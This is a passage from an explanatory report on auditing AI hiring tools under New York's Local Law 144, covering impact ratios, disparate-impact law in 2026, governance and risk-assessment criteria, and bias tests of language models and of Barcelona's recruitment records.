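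Under Q.E, the vendor states whether its metric is selection rates or scoring rates, and the auditor checks the definition. A selection rate must count all of a group's outcomes, so a vendor cannot leave out women whom the software rejected at an earlier stage. A scoring rate must use the median of the whole sample, because comparing each group with its own median would give a ratio close to 1 whatever the software did.

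Q.F requires the vendor to identify the "favoured" group, which is the one with the highest selection rate. Suppose the software selects 40 per cent of Asian women, 32 per cent of white men and 30 per cent of black men. The correct ratio for black men is 0.75, because Asian women are the favoured group. Comparing black men with white men would wrongly give 0.94. The racial groups should follow the federal categories, and the vendor must justify any substitutes. The vendor must also cover every combination of race and gender. If the software selects 40 of 100 white men, 20 of 100 white women, 20 of 100 black men and 40 of 100 black women, the rate is 30 per cent for each gender and each race. The ratios for gender and race are therefore all 1, even though the software selects white women and black men half as often as the other two groups. An auditor would reject an analysis that covered only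 race and gender separately.

Under Q.G the vendor reports the impact ratios together with their uncertainty. A common approximation puts the standard error of the ratio's logarithm at

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

For the 300 men and 200 women, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.078, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.72 to 0.97 around the ratio of 0.83. The range excludes 1, in line with the z-test, but it includes 0.8, so the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths threshold. For the 6 men and 4 women, the range is 0.25 to 1.8, which is nearly useless. An auditor should reject a ratio reported without an error estimate. If a ratio is below 0.8, the vendor must also justify "why the disfavored group is disadvantaged", but it does not have to close the gap.

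Q.G also keeps the city's exemption for groups below 2 per cent of the sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption because it removes small groups that may be especially exposed to bias. Their census figures put New Yorkers of two or more races at about 3.4 per cent of the population, with women making up 1.83 per cent and men 1.57 per cent. An audit whose data matched the city could therefore report results for the group as a whole but omit the separate results for women and men.

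The usual reason for leaving out small groups is that their statistics are unreliable, but a group's percentage of the file is a poor measure of reliability. Under a 2 per cent threshold, an auditor could drop a group of 1,900 from a file of 100,000 candidates, even though, if a quarter of the group were selected, its ratio could be estimated to within about 8 per cent. In a file of 600, the auditor would have to keep a group of 12, which is exactly 2 per cent, although its ratio would be much less reliable.

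Q.H requires vendors that use selection rates to test for significance, using the z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. But the criterion doesn't specify whether the 30 applies to each group or to both together, which matters when a vendor compares 12 people with 1,000. It also sets no significance level and includes no correction for repeated testing. If a vendor made ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, an impartial tool would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A significant difference does not by itself cause a vendor to fail the audit, because Q.H governs only how the vendor does the calculation.

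### Problems with the median

Vendors can calculate the scoring rate without knowing where each customer sets its cut-off. But the rate counts applicants who score above the median, and hardly any employer interviews half of its applicants.

Suppose two groups of 100 people take an assessment, and 50 in each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 0.5, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer then interviews the top 20 candidates, of whom 16 come from one group and 4 from the other. At the interview cut-off, the rates are 0.16 and 0.04 and the ratio is 0.25. The difference in rates is statistically significant (z = 2.8). This can happen when the two groups have the same median score but one group's scores are more spread out, so that it has more people at both extremes. A ratio calculated at the median can also overstate the disparity in interviews. If 60 people in one group and 40 in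 the other score above the median, the ratio is 0.67, even if the top 20 divides equally.

Lam and colleagues describe a ranking tool that could go wrong in this way. It shows candidates to recruiters in pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. The tool rejects nobody, but the end of the first page works as a cut-off. Lam and colleagues want an auditor who finds this in the vendor's risk assessment to tell the colleague checking the statistics, who should then decide whether the metric is still appropriate. The obvious remedy is to calculate a second ratio at the page break. However, the city doesn't require a vendor to publish that ratio, and the rules on settings and significance in Q.D and Q.H apply only to selection rates.

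Coarse scores can also make the impact ratio undefined. If more than half of the candidates get five stars out of five, the median is five stars and nobody can score above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. People who work on hiring software sometimes overstate its authority. For instance, the city's rules for Local Law 144 contain no 80 per cent threshold, but Galdon Clavell and González Sendino treat that figure as the law's standard for acceptable performance and complain that nobody enforces it.

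The rule also does not decide whether an employer has broken federal law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

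An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step of the analysis, and is not enough to complete that step, because a gap in outcomes may have some cause other than the software. A haulage firm whose software rejects everyone without a lorry licence might have a ratio of 0.5 for women and still have a good defence, while a firm with a ratio of 0.83 might lose if its software scored something irrelevant to the work. Lam and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Watkins, McKenna and Chen that makes this objection in its title, *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*. The Guidelines do not treat 0.8 as decisive either. A ratio above 0.8 can amount to adverse impact if the gap is significant both statistically and in practice, and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small.

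The rule is easier to defend as a way to decide what to investigate. It needs only a count of who applied and who got through, not information about who would have done the job well, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept this as a sensible reason to use the ratio. An employer with forty types of job can calculate forty sets of ratios in an afternoon and send the worst to a statistician. Lam and colleagues use 0.8 similarly, requiring the vendor to explain any ratio below it.

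How well the four-fifths rule works as a screen depends on the sample size. Suppose a tool gives everyone the same 30 per cent chance of selection. With 100 people in each of two groups, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about three times in ten by luck. With 1,000 in each group, this will happen about one time in a thousand. The rule raises few false alarms in large samples, but it still misses gaps like the one between 0.30 and 0.25. A significance test alongside it would detect that gap and dismiss many of the false alarms. Screening also depends on somebody following up the results, which Local Law 144 does not require.

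Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's deeper objection, which applies whatever the threshold, is that equal ratios do not show that a tool judges people accurately or treats them alike. Software that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 but be useless for hiring. A tool might also mark people down for the languages they speak, a stand-in for ethnicity, and still select similar proportions of each group because another feature offset the effect. The ratio also covers only the software's part in the decision, and human interviewers may later undo a balanced shortlist or correct an unbalanced one. These points are sound, although they also help Eticas.ai promote the fuller audit it offers.

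### Federal policy in late 2026

The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company had required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black workers and were not significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026).

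The Office of Legal Counsel went much further in its opinion of 9 June 2026, which called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. The Office argued that this liability pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others.

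The Office keeps the three-step test but makes each step harder for the complainant. The complainant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity. The employer needs only a reasonable link between the practice and a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. Any alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account. On this reading, a low impact ratio for hiring software would rarely establish liability by itself, though it could still help show intentional discrimination.

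In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows defends the older approach. She argues that the existing legal test, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, is the right one. She thinks this test matters more with AI because the software can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

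Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is expected to produce a validation study, which is evidence that the process predicts or reflects job performance. The Office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study, and considers them far more than Title VII requires. If the presumption instead favours employers, a rejected applicant has to show that the software's scores have no plausible connection with the work, which would be difficult for someone who cannot examine the software.

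The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

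Federal agencies, however, have largely abandoned the doctrine. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but had apparently not published a final rule by early December 2026. The Guidelines therefore seem to remain formally in effect, though the EEOC is unlikely to apply them. Withdrawing them would not change Title VII, because the statute lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

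The changes could affect New York's audits most directly through reporting. In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Local Law 144 takes its demographic categories from that federal report, so the city may need to write them into its own rules. The Uniform Guidelines also give employers a reason to record applicants' race and sex. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines and employers stop asking, there will be more candidates whose race or sex auditors do not know.

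## Reviewing governance and risk assessment

A vendor can calculate its impact ratios correctly but test the wrong component, or send the results to people with no power to change the software. Lam and colleagues add six criteria on governance and risk assessment that are meant to expose such failings.

Lam and colleagues argue that calculating an impact ratio involves choices, such as which component to test and what counts as a favourable outcome, and that a vendor that has never considered how its software could harm applicants has little basis for making them well. If nobody in the company is responsible for bias, nobody has to revisit those choices when the software changes or act on a bad result. They cite earlier research on the limits of purely mathematical views of bias and their own experience with clients, but they do not compare companies that assess risk and assign responsibility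 for bias with companies that don't. Reviews of governance and risk assessment are also voluntary, so a vendor that finds them burdensome can lawfully hire an auditor who leaves them out.

### An accountable party and its duties

G.A requires the auditee to have a party that is accountable for risks related to disparate impact, preferably a committee, though a single person is acceptable. The evidence must clearly show that this party owns and manages those risks. Suppose the vendor of the résumé-screening software names a committee of its head of data science, a lawyer and a product manager. If the lawyer tells the auditor that data science deals with bias, and the head of data science thinks the lawyer does, no one on the committee owns the risk.

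Under G.B, the vendor must define the party's duties, including owning, managing and monitoring the risks. The party must also have influence over changes to the product. G.C requires proof that the party carried out its duties before the audit began.

Lam and colleagues accept committee charters, written procedures and testimony as evidence for these criteria. Suppose the vendor submits a two-page charter, dated January, for a "Responsible AI Committee" that must meet every quarter, review bias results and delay releases if necessary. The charter is reasonable evidence that the vendor has defined the committee's duties, but no evidence that anyone has performed them. Minutes of three meetings at which the committee "noted the bias report" are slightly stronger evidence, although a committee that did nothing could have produced the same minutes.

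A recorded disagreement would be more convincing. Suppose the committee learned in April that the women's impact ratio fell to 0.71 at the strict cut-off most customers used, and it refused to let the product manager release the new version to a large customer who was waiting. If the minutes record the argument, the engineers' task list contains the changes the committee asked for, and the release log shows a three-week delay, the auditor has three records that different people made for different purposes and that would take some effort to forge.

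A committee that has never objected to anything is harder to judge, because there may have been nothing in the software to object to. The auditor can ask the committee what result would have made it object, and whether it decided this before seeing the figures.

G.C sets no minimum for how long the committee must have been at work. A committee that the vendor set up a week before the audit and that met once could satisfy the wording. The bias analysis it was supposed to oversee might then have been done months before the committee existed.

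### Effective challenge

The requirement that the accountable party can influence the product comes from banking. Lam and colleagues refer auditors to "effective challenge", a principle in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the United States.) Effective challenge means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The 2011 guidance makes it depend on three things:

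- Incentives: reviewers have more reason to criticise a model if they are separate from its developers, and if pay and company culture reward criticism.
- Competence: reviewers need the technical knowledge to analyse the model.
- Influence: reviewers need explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the backing of senior managers, or nobody may act on their findings.

The guidance also warns that a model's users are unreliable critics because they seldom question results that benefit them. The same is likely true in hiring, where a recruiter who gets a good shortlist in ten minutes has little reason to ask who is missing from it.

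The governance criteria mention only one of the three conditions, influence. They do not explicitly require the accountable party to understand statistics or to be separate from the developers. A product manager whose bonus depends on the release date has considerable influence over the product. An auditor who read the criterion literally could accept that manager as the accountable party, but one who applied the whole banking principle would not. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), an earlier article from the same company, is more demanding. It recommends an ethics officer or committee that has some independence, can recognise harms beyond legal compliance, and knows enough technical language to talk to developers.

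The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge and defines it in much the same way, as work for people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

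The revised guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, so it would not cover résumé software built on a large language model even if a bank used the software. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate these systems. The framework uses the term "super intelligence", which now replaces "artificial intelligence" in the OCC's documents. One of its sixteen components includes independent challenge, but the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

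An auditor who applies G.B in late 2026 is therefore relying on a document its issuers have withdrawn. The principle has survived almost unchanged and is still a sensible test of whether a committee has real influence. But a vendor that objects can now reply that even banks don't have to follow it.

### What the risk assessment must contain

R.A requires a risk assessment of the tool, completed less than a year before the auditor issues the audit. The age of the bias analysis is instead measured from the start of the audit. A vendor could therefore run its bias analysis in March, begin the audit in June and write the risk assessment in July. This would meet both deadlines, but the risk assessment is required so that it can inform the bias analysis, and here it would be written too late to do so.

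R.B covers how the vendor identifies risks. The vendor must consider bias at every stage of the system's life, and Lam and colleagues suggest using a catalogue of biases from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. For the résumé software, a designer may have assumed that steady employment signals reliability. The training data may come from employers who hired mostly from a few universities. After the sale, recruiters may treat a score as final. The vendor must also show that it knows whom its decisions could affect at each stage.

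R.C requires the vendor to evaluate the risks from the perspectives of several affected groups, inside and outside the company, and to explain how and how much each risk affects them. The evaluation can be numerical or descriptive, but it must be "sufficiently rigorous", cover more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity, and include reasons. R.C does not require the vendor to speak to any of these people, so its staff could write down what they imagine a rejected applicant would think. An auditor can check for this by interviewing the people who contributed to the assessment and asking, for instance, how they know that misread foreign degrees are rare.

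The vendor can satisfy R.A to R.C without reducing any of the risks. It can rate a risk as high, justify the rating and leave the software unchanged. Pressure to act can come only from the governance criteria, which require the accountable party to manage risks.

### Finding and ranking the harms

Hasan and colleagues describe how a team could produce such an assessment, which they call an "ethical risk assessment". They regard it as advice to the client, not as an independent audit. Their method is based on four years of work for clients of BABL AI, which sells these assessments. The article's examples are not real cases because of client confidentiality. In indirect verification, the auditee would do the assessment and the auditor would review it.

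The assessors first look for everyone whose interests or rights the system could affect. They search academic research and news reports for harms that similar technology has caused, then talk to customers, users, developers and support staff. For hiring software, they would also interview applicants about the application process and ask the people who narrow down the shortlist how they use the software and what training they have had. The assessors do not rank anything yet, to avoid discarding an unfamiliar harm too early. Their broad definition of harm includes lost privacy, lost autonomy and unfair treatment.

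They then group the harms by the product feature that causes them and ask how essential that feature is. If the product could do without the feature, the client may be able to remove it easily. Finally, they estimate each harm's likelihood and magnitude and multiply the two. They do the same for the closest non-AI alternative, which here is recruiters reading the résumés themselves.

With invented scores from 1 to 5, part of the assessment for the résumé software might look like this:

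| Possible harm | Likelihood | Severity | Score with software | Score without software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with career breaks rank too low | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Applicants with foreign degrees rank too low | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Recruiters never open low-ranked résumés | 5 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Applicants' personal data leak | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Career breaks and foreign degrees have the same score with the software. The comparison ranks foreign degrees above career breaks, because recruiters already hold career breaks against people but can look up a university they do not recognise. The unopened résumés stand out in both the score and the comparison.

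The arithmetic is less exact than it looks, because a severity of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2, and a rare disaster can get the same score as a common nuisance. The comparison with human recruiters can also make the software look more harmless than it is. Recruiters differ, so a parent returning to work may find one who doesn't mind the career gap, but that is less likely if forty employers use the same software. A single score doesn't show who bears the harm. Hasan and colleagues allow for this in their example of self-driving cars that hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. If the cars' accidents fall more heavily on people of colour than human drivers' accidents do, assessors should still count the harm as significant.

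The results of the risk assessment then determine what the bias test measures. The team and the client choose provisional tests at the start and may add others after the assessment. They then keep the scope fixed to preserve some independence. For résumé software, Hasan and colleagues would look for features that stand in for race, gender or class, such as school names and hobbies. They would also compare how often the software rejects strong candidates from each group. This false-negative rate relates more directly to the harm than an impact ratio does, but someone has to determine independently who the strong candidates were.

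The bias test can in turn change the risk assessment. If it shows that the software handles foreign degrees correctly, the estimated likelihood of that harm falls. Some harms need a remedy that testing the software would not reveal. Hasan and colleagues found that misunderstandings often caused harm to users, and that clear communication could have prevented these misunderstandings.

### The first page of a ranking

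If the vendor of a ranking tool finds in its risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page, its statistics should measure who gets onto that page, which an impact ratio based on the median score does not do.

Suppose the tool ranks applicants for 100 vacancies, each with 50 men and 50 women, and shows ten people per page. Half of the men and half of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 1. But the first pages contain 600 men and 400 women. That is 12 per cent of the 5,000 men and 8 per cent of the 5,000 women, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

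The vendor could refine this if it knows how recruiters behave. Suppose they contact 30 per cent of the people on first pages, 10 per cent on second pages and 1 per cent after that. The second pages hold 540 men and 460 women, and the remaining pages 3,860 men and 4,140 women. The expected number of contacts is then:

men: (600 × 0.30) + (540 × 0.10) + (3,860 × 0.01) ≈ 273

women: (400 × 0.30) + (460 × 0.10) + (4,140 × 0.01) ≈ 207

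Because the groups are the same size, the ratio is 207 ÷ 273, or 0.76. This is higher than the first-page ratio because some women on later pages also hear from recruiters. Counting actual contacts would be simpler but would mix the effect of the ranking with the recruiters' own preferences. The weighted figure applies the same contact rate to everyone on a page, so the disparity comes from the tool's ranking.

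An auditor could ask the vendor to treat a place on the first page as the favourable outcome. The criteria for selection rates would then apply, and the vendor would have to disclose the page length, defend the default and test the difference for significance. The page length matters because with twenty people per page, the first pages would hold 1,140 men and 860 women, a ratio of 0.75. A ranking tool can also work without pages, so the vendor might reduce the harm by changing the display without retraining the model.

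The auditor might find it hard to insist on any of this, because a vendor that used the median and reported a ratio of 1 would have followed the criterion for scoring rates exactly.

### Certifying a management system

The broadest process reviews cover how an organisation handles AI in general, whereas a New York audit covers one tool. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in late 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI. Outside bodies can certify that organisations providing, developing or using AI systems meet the standard. The IEC (2025), one of the standard's two publishers, classifies this certification as a third-party assessment.

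The certificate applies to the management system and does not certify that any particular product is accurate or fair. The vendor of the résumé software could hold one even if the software had an impact ratio of 0.5 for women, provided the vendor had suitable procedures for finding and handling such problems. An auditor could accept the certificate as some evidence for the governance criteria, after checking that it covers the part of the company that makes the hiring tool. The auditor would still need proof that the accountable party had dealt with this tool's bias.

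A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. It came out in July 2025 and adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Its purpose, according to ISO (2025), is to ensure that certifiers have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that work with AI. Because the market is new, it includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains. BSI, the British national standards body, wanted to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors, the journalist Tom Quinn reported. (BSI also sells certification, so it benefits from confidence in the market.)

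Local Law 144 has no rules on auditors' competence comparable to those in ISO/IEC 42006. But ISO/IEC 42006 came out about a year and a half after the standard it supports, so a certificate from 2024 does not show that the certifier met the later rules. Access is also a weakness, because ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the text, whereas Lam and colleagues want anyone to be able to read the criteria behind an audit. It is unclear how many organisations had obtained certificates by late 2026.

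### Paperwork and vague criteria

*Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), by the research group AI Now Institute, criticises reviews of this type. AI Now agrees that purely technical tests treat bias too narrowly, as a fixable flaw in the software. But it argues that "socio-technical" reviews, which also examine the people and organisations around the software, have not moved from theory into practice and tend to rely on "vague and underspecified benchmarks". It also expects audits to become a "checkbox" exercise that companies accept as a cost of doing business.

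The governance and risk criteria give some support to both complaints. About four of the eleven sub-criteria are fairly precise: whether a committee or individual is accountable, whether the written duties cover the right subjects, whether someone carried out those duties before the audit, and whether the risk assessment is recent enough. Two auditors would usually agree on the answers, but these requirements are also the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. The other seven cover more important questions, such as whether the committee has real influence and whether the evaluation is rigorous, but two competent auditors could easily disagree on them. Making the criteria more precise would therefore reduce disagreement between auditors, but it could also make the criteria easier to satisfy with paperwork.

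Lam and colleagues rely on trained judgment and interviews to deal with this. Someone who copied a risk assessment from a template will probably struggle to explain its ratings to an auditor. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the review only collects paperwork, but a weaker answer to the criticism that it is vague, because a reader of the report cannot tell how strict the auditor was. Lam and colleagues warn that overly restrictive legal requirements can turn an audit into a checklist, while overly broad ones can make it ineffective.

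Requiring evidence of a decision would improve these audits. The vendor could have to show a case where the risk assessment or the committee changed the product, or where the committee considered a change and recorded why it rejected it. Auditors could check this fairly consistently, and a charter alone would not satisfy the requirement. Companies would no doubt learn to stage small changes, but even a staged change would have to appear in the release log.

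AI Now's more basic objection is that audits regulate procedure and set no limit on harm. It contrasts them with inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms, which checked whether the company had broken a clearly stated rule. The New York criteria contain no such rule for outcomes. A vendor could document that its software disadvantages women returning from maternity leave, explain convincingly why it rated the harm as it did, and pass R.C. Better auditing cannot correct this as long as Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparities.

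AI Now also cites a concern that accountability work crowds out the question of whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. The method of Hasan and colleagues partly addresses that question, because it compares the software with an alternative that does not use AI, and the alternative could prove better. But R.A to R.C do not include this comparison, so a vendor can pass without asking whether employers should use the software at all.

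AI Now's last criticism is that audits place the main burden of accountability on the people with the fewest resources. In New York the vendor or employer pays for the audit, but a rejected applicant who wants to use the result has to find the published summary, interpret it and bring a complaint. The review of governance and risk gives her little help, because even a full public report under Lam and colleagues' procedure only has to state whether the vendor met R.C, and can leave out the harms the vendor identified.

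## Testing the system directly

An auditor can find out how the résumé software treats applicants without relying on the vendor's risk assessment or bias figures. The auditor could submit test applications to the software and record the scores, or calculate selection rates from the employers' hiring records. Technical testing has four main methods: paired applications, large-scale querying, analysis of outcome records, and inspection of a model's code, training data or internals.

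### Paired applications

In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that differ only in a protected trait, usually signalled by the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively black names. To use the method on software, a tester only needs to be able to submit applications and see the decisions.

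In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran paired tests on 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

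A pair that gets the same answer twice adds nothing to the gap, which depends only on the split decisions:

gap = (b − c) ÷ N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c is the number in which only the black-named applicant did, and N is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was therefore 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test, which uses only the split pairs, checks whether chance could explain this:

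χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, the value would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so a value of 186 effectively rules out chance.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their sample contains only one model from 2023. They also tested bare models with a short instruction. A vendor's product adds its own prompts, filters and cut-offs, so an auditor would still have to test the product.

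A paired test isolates the effect of the name, which an impact ratio cannot do, but it can miss a disparity that an impact ratio would reveal. Suppose the résumé software rejects everyone with a career break and selects 40 per cent of everyone else. Fifty of 1,000 male applicants and 250 of 1,000 female applicants have had a career break. The software selects 380 men and 300 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.79. In a paired test, the man and the woman have the same work history, so the gap is zero. To find the problem, the tester would have to vary whether the résumé includes a career break.

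### How the design of a test affects its result

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured several outputs for the same applicants. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. They ran every version through five language models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior HR expert. The design called for about 1.49 million requests.

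In both roles, every model's average salary estimate was between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. The lists of recommended jobs leaned only slightly towards management for men, so a tester who had collected only those lists would have reported very little bias. The written assessments of women used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about agency than those of men.

The salary gap reflects word choice as well as sex, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, with 300 résumés and four models, in which both versions used the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when they were acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were acting as a senior expert. Where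 the researchers detected this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

Tonneau and colleagues, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the cue.

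Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear demographic bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

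A finding of no bias means little if the test could not have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether theirs could by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis reliably detected the larger disparities but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias.

The order of the candidates and the obviousness of the test both noticeably affected the results. The candidate at the top of a list gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect the testers measured. When four applications differed only in the name, the models tied them every time, which is poor evidence of how they would rank real applicants, whose qualifications differ. The models' answers to an open question about the purpose of the request described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. When the testers disguised the comparison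 among applications of varying quality, the answers offered that explanation only 2 per cent of the time.

These results limit how far an auditor can generalise. Vohra and Ravikiran write that an audit "certifies the interface and wording it tests", so if the vendor's customers use ranked lists, a paired test of single scores doesn't cover those lists.

### Searching for harms nobody listed

In a paired test, the tester has to decide beforehand which trait might matter. With large-scale querying, the tester also submits inputs and collects outputs, but can vary many things at once and look for patterns.

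Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They used a national survey of how Americans spend their time to generate scenarios, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 then made each choice in the role of people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters per group. They found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Some of the differences were ones few auditors would have listed as a risk. For example, in 20 scenarios with a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9 per cent of the time, against 57.4 per cent for white, black and Asian characters.

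The number 506 does not measure how common bias is, because Alexander and colleagues discarded scenarios with little difference between groups and could replace a failed scenario up to three times. They also did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts, so some of the 506 are probably flukes. An auditor who searched the résumé software this way, varying hobbies, job gaps, foreign degrees and page layouts over thousands of applications, should therefore check any interesting result on a fresh set of applications.

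### Five years of records from Barcelona

Test applications use invented people and leave out what recruiters do with the software's output. Records of past decisions cover both the software and the recruiters. To analyze these records, the auditor needs the employer's data, including applicants' demographic details, but doesn't need access to the model.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports on an EU-funded audit that analysed records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas.ai, sells audits. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns it into search terms and enters them in TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each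 linking one candidate to one vacancy.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal:

- For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43 per cent of women and 9.45 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.786.
- For full-time jobs, it shortlisted 9.00 per cent of women and 11.87 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.758.
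- Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77.

The records contained almost nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6 per cent of the local labour force. The agency may have excluded older people, or someone may have cut them from the data.

Galdón-Clavell argues that a New York-style audit of overall rates would have found the system non-discriminatory. But the equal rates are for hiring and the unequal ones are for shortlisting, so they are not directly comparable. The gender gap in shortlisting was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, so an audit of shortlisting that year would have found it without breaking the data down by salary. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to less than 1.3 points, so an audit from either year would have been a poor guide to the other.

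The auditor also could not determine from the records what caused the disparities. About 24 per cent of the records lacked the candidate's gender, and none included qualifications, skills or experience. TalentClue's owner did not disclose its matching logic or any fairness tests it had run to the auditor or to the agency that used the platform. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The disparities could have come from the software, the analysts, the mix of candidates or some combination. Submitting paired applications to TalentClue might have helped to separate the software's effect from the others.

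### Levels of access

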